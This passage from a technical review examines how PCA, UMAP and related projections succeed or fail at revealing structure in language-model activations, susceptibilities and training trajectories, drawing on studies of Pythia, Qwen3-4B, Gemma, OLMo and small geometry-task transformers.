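This is good evidence that PCA had found the tokens that drive the circuit's formation, because the researchers selected the tokens by their position on the component and the selection worked. The failure itself is not surprising, since the model had no repeated sequences from which to learn to continue them. None of the four conditions changed the weight of an equal number of unrelated tokens, so the experiment doesn't show how specific the effect is.

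To test the fin, Wang and Murfet replaced every run of spaces in the training text with a single space, or with a line break if the run ended in one. They then made a UMAP plot of the new model's susceptibilities on the original text. The tokens that had formed the fin were now spread out towards one end of the cloud. To try to grow a new fin in another model, they gave each closing curly bracket in the training text a 50% chance of becoming a run of 1 to 50 closing curly brackets. A new fin appeared, with its tokens ordered by the number of brackets before them.

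Wang and Murfet consider the new fin the stronger result because creating structure is harder than destroying it. But the plots test the removal of the old fin more cleanly. Both spacing plots use the same kind of text, so the difference between them must come mainly from what the models learned. The plot with the bracket fin uses the modified text, which contains many long runs of brackets that the original lacks, so some of the fin could come from the change in text. Plotting the original model's susceptibilities on the modified text would show how much.

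### Larger models

Baker and colleagues did not expect PCA alone to be enough for larger models, which learn more complicated patterns. In the main follow-up, *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) did not base their conclusions on UMAP or PCA plots. They computed susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in Pythia-14M, a model with 14 million weights, and included a UMAP plot whose role they call "purely illustrative". To find clusters, they first removed the variation common to all heads, which amounts to dropping the first principal component. They then linked each token to its nearest neighbours in the remaining data and searched for groups with few links to tokens outside the group.

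The researchers found 510 clusters. Asterisks used for multiplication belong to different clusters from those used to format text, while different variable names after a multiplication sign share a cluster. About half of the clusters matched features that a sparse autoencoder had found in the activations of Pythia-70M. A sparse autoencoder describes each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The match is useful support for the clusters because activations and susceptibilities are very different measurements, although the two sets of results come from models of different sizes.

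The 510 groups also held together better than random groups when Gordon and colleagues recomputed the neighbours with susceptibilities from models of up to 1.4 billion weights. But a new search in the larger models found only 241 to 358 clusters. Larger models presumably learn more patterns, so the drop probably comes more from the method than from the models. Gordon and colleagues suggest that sampling is harder and distances are noisier in models with more weights and heads. Their study compares trained models of different sizes and does not follow one through training, so it doesn't show whether UMAP would reveal new stages in a larger model. Cost is one obstacle to testing this, since Baker and colleagues spent about $5,000 to compute susceptibilities for a single checkpoint of the model with 1.4 billion weights.

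The measurement may also be less reliable at that size. Estimating susceptibilities requires sampling weights close to the trained ones, usually with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which combines training-like steps with random noise and a pull back towards the starting point. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, examined this procedure as a way to estimate the local learning coefficient of Pythia-1B. With the standard pull, the procedure moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions. When the pull was strong enough to prevent this, the estimate reflected only the pull.

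Ji and colleagues did not test susceptibilities, and the problem may not affect a model with 3 million weights. But PCA and UMAP start from the same table of susceptibilities, so agreement between the two projections can't reveal an error in the table. Detecting one requires outside measurements, such as the attention patterns in the retraining experiments. For Pythia-1B, Ji and colleagues restricted the draws to a region where the predictions stay the same, then compared the results with the effect of removing each head or other component at all 154 published checkpoints. Changes in how steeply the loss rises around a component tracked changes in that effect, with a median partial rank correlation of 0.51. Much of the agreement came from a trend shared by the whole model, so here too the part specific to individual components was harder to see.

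## When does a two-dimensional linear plot hide structure in a language model?

A two-dimensional linear plot hides structure that spreads over more than two directions. It also hides structure in directions with little variance, such as the spacing fin in the UMAP plots of susceptibilities. PCA can still show a curved structure perfectly if it lies in one plane, as a circle does.

A loop that winds through many dimensions is harder to plot. Let $\theta$ run once from 0 to 360 degrees, and give each point the 16 coordinates

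$$(\cos\theta,\ \sin\theta,\ \cos2\theta,\ \sin2\theta,\ \dots,\ \cos8\theta,\ \sin8\theta).$$

The points still form one closed loop. If they are evenly spaced in $\theta$, all 16 coordinates have the same variance and no two are correlated, so any two principal components account for 2/16, or 12.5%, of the variance.

As with the ten equidistant classes, PCA's choice of directions is arbitrary, but some choices are much better than others. Plotting $\sin\theta$ against $\cos\theta$ puts each point at its own angle on a circle. Plotting $\sin8\theta$ against $\cos8\theta$ also gives a circle, but the loop goes around it eight times, so points 45 degrees apart overlap. Each plot captures 12.5% of the variance.

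A neighbour graph can recover the loop without choosing a direction. The squared distance between two points that are $\delta$ apart on the loop is

$$17-\frac{\sin(8.5\,\delta)}{\sin(\delta/2)} .$$

With 360 points spaced one degree apart, adjacent points are 0.25 apart, while points separated by 20 degrees or more are all between 3.8 and 4.6 apart. Each point's nearest neighbours are therefore the ones beside it on the loop, and linking them gives a ring that UMAP or Isomap can draw. But a round ring distorts the larger distances. Points 20 degrees apart and points opposite each other are both exactly 4 apart in the data, but on the ring the first distance is only 17% of the second.

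The plot of $\sin\theta$ against $\cos\theta$ is a linear projection that shows the whole loop, so low explained variance doesn't prove that a nonlinear method is necessary. A regression on $\theta$ would find this projection, but PCA can miss it because all directions have the same variance.

### Digits and carries

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, report a similar failure of PCA in the language model Qwen3-4B. They gave the model 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers and recorded the last layer's 2,560 activations just before it wrote the fifth digit of each answer. That digit depends on the sum of the three digits in its column and on the carry (0, 1 or 2) from the columns to the right.

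In the UMAP plot, the activations form ten regions, one for each digit the model writes, and each region divides into strips according to the carry. Activations whose column sums end in the same digit form a thread through neighbouring regions. For example, a column sum ending in 1 produces the digit 1 without a carry, 2 with a carry of 1, and 3 with a carry of 2. The model's mistakes are mostly off by one, and their activations tend to lie in the gaps between regions. t-SNE shows the same arrangement, but PCA shows only coarse clusters of digits, and its two components explain only 9.76% and 8.22% of the variance.

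With 50 neighbours, the trustworthiness was 0.863 for PCA, 0.991 for t-SNE and 0.995 for UMAP. The high t-SNE and UMAP scores are good evidence that the regions in those plots group activations that really are close, but much weaker evidence for the threads. Suppose the 10,000 points form 30 equal groups, one for each combination of digit and carry, and every point is closer to its own group than to any other. A plot that kept the groups apart but placed the points at random within each group would still score 0.988. Even a plot that separated only the ten digits would score about 0.95.

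The scores also can't show whether a thread really passes from one region to the next. Each of these groups would have about 333 points, so a point's 50 nearest neighbours would all fit inside its own group. Someone could rearrange the groups on the page without changing the trustworthiness.

Wen and colleagues' logistic regression probes, which use only weighted sums of the activations, identified the last digit of the column sum with 98.6% accuracy and the carry with 96.8%. Some linear directions therefore distinguish the carries, but they are not the two with the most variance. This suggests a simpler explanation for PCA's failure than the nonlinear structure that Wen and colleagues infer from it. A projection onto the probes' directions might show the strips, but the probes don't show whether the threads are straight or curved.

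Checks that don't use a two-dimensional projection give better evidence for the threads. The researchers define a "carry potential", the exact size of the carry before rounding down. If the next two columns to the right add up to 14 and 11, the potential is $1.4+0.11=1.51$ and the carry is 1. In the original 2,560 dimensions, they measured how far the activations on each thread were from the average of a reference group. For most threads, plotting this distance against the carry potential gave a V. Three separate clusters would also give a rough V, so this alone doesn't establish a continuous thread.

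The model's mistakes are more convincing evidence because their pattern comes only from the problems and the answers, so no projection could have created it. Mistakes are most frequent when the carry potential is close to a whole number and rarest about halfway between two whole numbers. This fits the hypothesis that noise with a standard deviation of about 0.05 disturbs the carry potential before rounding ($R^2=0.80$). The researchers also pushed four activations along the line between two neighbouring groups. The output digit changed after pushes of about 0.1 and 0.3 for the two activations that had produced wrong answers, and about 0.5 for the two that had produced right answers. This is a small sample, but it shows that the direction affects the output.

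### Emotions and hidden reasoning steps

A two-dimensional plot can capture little of the variance and still show a pattern that interests researchers. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, Choi and Weber (2026) prompted Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B to name the emotion in Reddit comments. For every pair of emotions, they trained a linear classifier on the model's activations to distinguish the two, and used its accuracy as the distance between them. They then plotted the emotions with a linear method, classical multidimensional scaling, and a nonlinear one, Isomap.

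The linear plots put neutral comments near the tip of a V, with positive emotions along one arm and negative emotions along the other. Psychologists have found a similar shape when people rate emotions by how pleasant and how intense they are. After rotation and scaling, the plots matched such ratings better than chance in 36 of Gemma's 42 layers and 17 of Mistral's 32. A linear plot can show the bend in the V because the V lies in a plane. Isomap partly straightened it into a line. Choi and Weber conclude that the emotions have some nonlinear structure but that a linear description works well.

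Most of the variance was outside these plots. The researchers measured its spread with the participation ratio,

$$\frac{(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2},$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along direction $i$. If $m$ directions share the variance equally, the ratio is $m$. It was about 17 for Gemma and between 9 and 14 for Mistral. With 20 emotions for Gemma and 16 for Mistral, the highest possible values are 19 and 15, so the emotions were close to equidistant.

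Some of this comes from the choice of distance. The distance between two emotions was measured by accuracy, which can't exceed 100% and averaged above 90% at every layer in Gemma, so most pairs received nearly the same distance. Choi and Weber got the same main findings with cosine distance, which can still differ between pairs that are perfectly separated, so the V is less likely to be an artefact of using accuracy.

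Duraipandian, Boyane and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems*, also used linear and nonlinear plots together, but they did not test which was more faithful. They studied two methods, CODI and COCONUT, that train a language model to reason in hidden vectors instead of written steps. Each model produced six such vectors for each of 8,792 school maths problems. They plotted the vectors with t-SNE, UMAP, PHATE and dynamic mode decomposition (DMD), a linear method that fits a matrix to predict each vector from the one before and takes the plot's axes from that matrix.

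In the DMD plots, CODI's vectors stay in two tight clusters, while COCONUT's start near the centre and spread outwards. The researchers interpret this as a contrast between a stable process and an unstable one. They calculated all their numerical measures from the original vectors, so distortions in the plots can't affect those measures.

The measures still need a baseline. For example, the cosine of the angle between successive moves was mostly negative for CODI, meaning that the path usually turned back. But the cosine would average about −0.5 even if the six vectors were unrelated random points, because each move starts where the previous one ended. Recalculating the cosine after shuffling the order of the steps would show how much of the turning depends on the actual sequence.

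### The share of variance changes during training

How much a flat plot leaves out can change greatly between checkpoints. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, followed this with two measures of how the variance is distributed. They took the last layer's activations at the final token of each of 15,000 texts. If $p_i$ is the share of the variance along principal component $i$, then

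$$\text{RankMe}=\exp\Bigl(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Bigr).$$

Like the participation ratio, RankMe equals $m$ if $m$ directions share the variance equally, so it is 16 for the winding loop. It gives more weight to the many small directions than the participation ratio does. The other measure is the decay exponent $\alpha$, which comes from fitting the variances to the power law

$$\lambda_i\propto i^{-\alpha}.$$

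A larger $\alpha$ means that the variance falls off faster from one component to the next. For a layer with 2,048 units, the width of Pythia-1B, an exact power law would give these values:

| Decay exponent | RankMe | Share held by the first two components |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 1,590 | 2% |
| 0.75 | about 880 | 7% |
| 1 | about 280 | 18% |
| 1.5 | about 20 | 53% |
| 2 | about 5 | 76% |

Real layers follow a power law only roughly, so anyone who publishes a plot should measure the share directly.

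In OLMo-2 and Pythia models, Li and colleagues found three phases in these measures, although the training loss fell almost steadily. During a short warm-up phase, the activations collapsed onto a few dominant directions. A PCA plot refitted during this phase would capture an unusually large share of the variance, even though the model's output was still mostly repetitive.

RankMe then grows two- to threefold during an expansion called "entropy-seeking". In the table, a threefold rise from 280 to 880 lowers the share in two components from 18% to 7%. A two-dimensional plot therefore leaves out more structure while the model's predictions come to match the frequencies of short word sequences in its training text. The model can form new distinctions in directions that the plot omits, so a plot that hardly changes is poor evidence that the model has stopped learning.

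In the last phase, called "compression-seeking", RankMe falls and the decay exponent rises. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, improves mostly in this phase. More of the variance now lies along the plotted directions, so groups can move apart in the plot even if they were already separate in the full space. Measuring the separation in all dimensions at each checkpoint would distinguish a newly formed group from one that has only become visible. Some models go through further rounds of expansion and compression, so the share of variance shown in the plots can rise and fall several times.

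A simplified model may explain why the phases occur. Li and colleagues analysed a linear network in which some classes are much more common than others and the representation has fewer dimensions than there are classes. Both conditions hold for language models, which predict tens of thousands of tokens with very unequal frequencies. The network separated the common classes first and then expanded its representation to predict them more confidently. When it later separated the rare classes, it reused the directions that were already large. With equally common classes, or with enough dimensions, the compression disappeared. These conditions can therefore produce the phases, but the analysis leaves out most of a transformer and doesn't show that they do so in real models.

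Even if a plot captured a large share of the variance, that would not make it a good summary of what a model can do. In an experiment on trained models, researchers either removed the leading principal components or kept only those, then measured accuracy on SciQ, a set of four-choice science questions.

| Model | Unchanged | Top 10 removed | Only top 10 kept | Only top 50 kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
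| Pythia-1B | 0.838 | 0.849 | 0.225 | 0.318 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.896 | 0.893 | 0.202 | 0.327 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.970 | 0.966 | 0.155 | 0.308 |

On SciQ, where guessing would give an accuracy of 0.25, the models did no better than chance with only the top ten principal components, and removing those ten made almost no difference. A PCA plot shows only two of them. Raghu and colleagues' image classifier needed only 25 directions, but it had far fewer possible outputs than a language model, and SVCCA did not select those directions by variance alone. The SciQ experiment doesn't show where the useful information lies, because the models may store it in several places, so that removing any one has little effect.

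Post-training also changes how much a two-dimensional plot leaves out. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, fine-tuning on example answers and on human preferences raised RankMe, while reinforcement learning on answers that a program could check lowered it. A plot that compares these stages should therefore state the explained variance for each.

### One subspace for all checkpoints

*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a fixed linear projection with many more than two dimensions is still not enough to follow a language model through training, at least for the readout, the matrix that turns the last layer's activations into a score for every token. The readout has one row of weights per token in the vocabulary, so each dot in a plot would be a token rather than an input.

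The researchers used PCA to fit one 256-dimensional subspace to the rows from all checkpoints together. It explained 0.41 of the variance in Pythia-160M and 0.23 in Pythia-1B. A random subspace of the same size would explain about 0.33 on average in Pythia-160M, whose rows have 768 dimensions, and 0.125 in Pythia-1B, whose rows have 2,048. PCA did only moderately better than that, and a two-dimensional plot would miss almost all of the variance.

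A shared subspace fits the rows poorly mainly because they fill most of the available dimensions at any one checkpoint. When He and colleagues refitted PCA to the final checkpoint alone, 512 components still explained only 26% to 41% of the variance in the larger models. Changes in the rows' directions during training could also worsen the fit.

A sparse dictionary, like those that sparse autoencoders learn, explained 0.92 of the variance in Pythia-160M with about 290 directions per row, and 0.86 in Pythia-1B with about 520. PCA makes all tokens share the same 256 directions, while the dictionary lets each token use its own selection. The dictionary also has more than a billion parameters and a separate version of every direction for each checkpoint, so the comparison doesn't show that it describes the data more compactly than PCA.

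Linear methods can still detect what the readout learns. In Pythia-160M, the researchers trained linear probes to recognise 35 categories of word, such as animal nouns, from the readout's rows. Median accuracy rose from 0.50 (chance) to 0.87 over training, and all 35 categories were recognisable by step 1,000 of 143,000. The subspace of the ten leading components also moved most between steps 128 and 512. Linear measurements could therefore date the readout's early reorganisation even if a two-dimensional plot didn't show it.

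The readout also affects plots that use a model's outputs or losses as coordinates, as many trajectory PCA plots do. At training step 512, a linear probe on the last layer of Pythia-6.9B classified sentence subjects as singular or plural almost perfectly, but the model's choice between verb forms such as "is" and "are" was still at chance. A plot of its outputs would therefore show the distinction later than it appears in the activations. A PCA plot of the activations could also miss it if they vary little along the direction that separates singular from plural.

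### A world map in two components

PCA works much better when the structure itself has only two dimensions. In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (Park, 2026), small six-layer transformers learned to answer geometry questions about 5,075 real cities. The questions identified cities by random numbers and never gave their coordinates. Park trained separate models on tasks such as computing the distance between two cities, the angle formed by three, or the compass direction from one to another.

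In PCA plots at six checkpoints, the cities formed threads in the model trained on distances, a sheet in the model trained on angles, and separate regional clusters in the model trained on compass directions. Each arrangement appeared within roughly the first 15% of training and then hardly changed, although accuracy kept improving. When Park trained one model on all seven tasks, the first two principal components showed a recognisable map of the world, nearly as clear as the one from a linear probe trained on the true coordinates.

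Park deliberately used a flat map instead of a globe so that linear methods could recover it. PCA's success here is therefore evidence about small models whose world is flat, not about language models in general.

Even in this favourable case, the PCA plots hid some differences. According to CKA, the model trained on distances had a representation unlike those of the other models, which Park says was not obvious from the plots. The plots also cannot establish that the arrangements stop changing early, because they would not show a change outside the plotted components. Comparing the checkpoints in all 256 dimensions would test that claim.

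In a further experiment, Park invented 100 cities in the Atlantic, called them Atlantis, and fine-tuned the seven-task model on questions about them. After fine-tuning on some combinations of tasks that included distance, the new cities lay off the sheet formed by the old ones. This separation looked slight in two dimensions but was large in three. In those cases, a probe trained on the old cities also located the new ones with errors almost ten times as large as after fine-tuning on other tasks.

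PCA is especially likely to miss such a small group. If it were fitted to all 5,175 cities, the Atlantis cities would make up only 2% of the points. A simple calculation shows that their distance from the sheet would have to exceed seven times the standard deviation along the sheet's narrower axis before the direction of that displacement became one of the first two components. At smaller distances, the plot would show the sheet from directly above, and Atlantis would appear to be part of the map.
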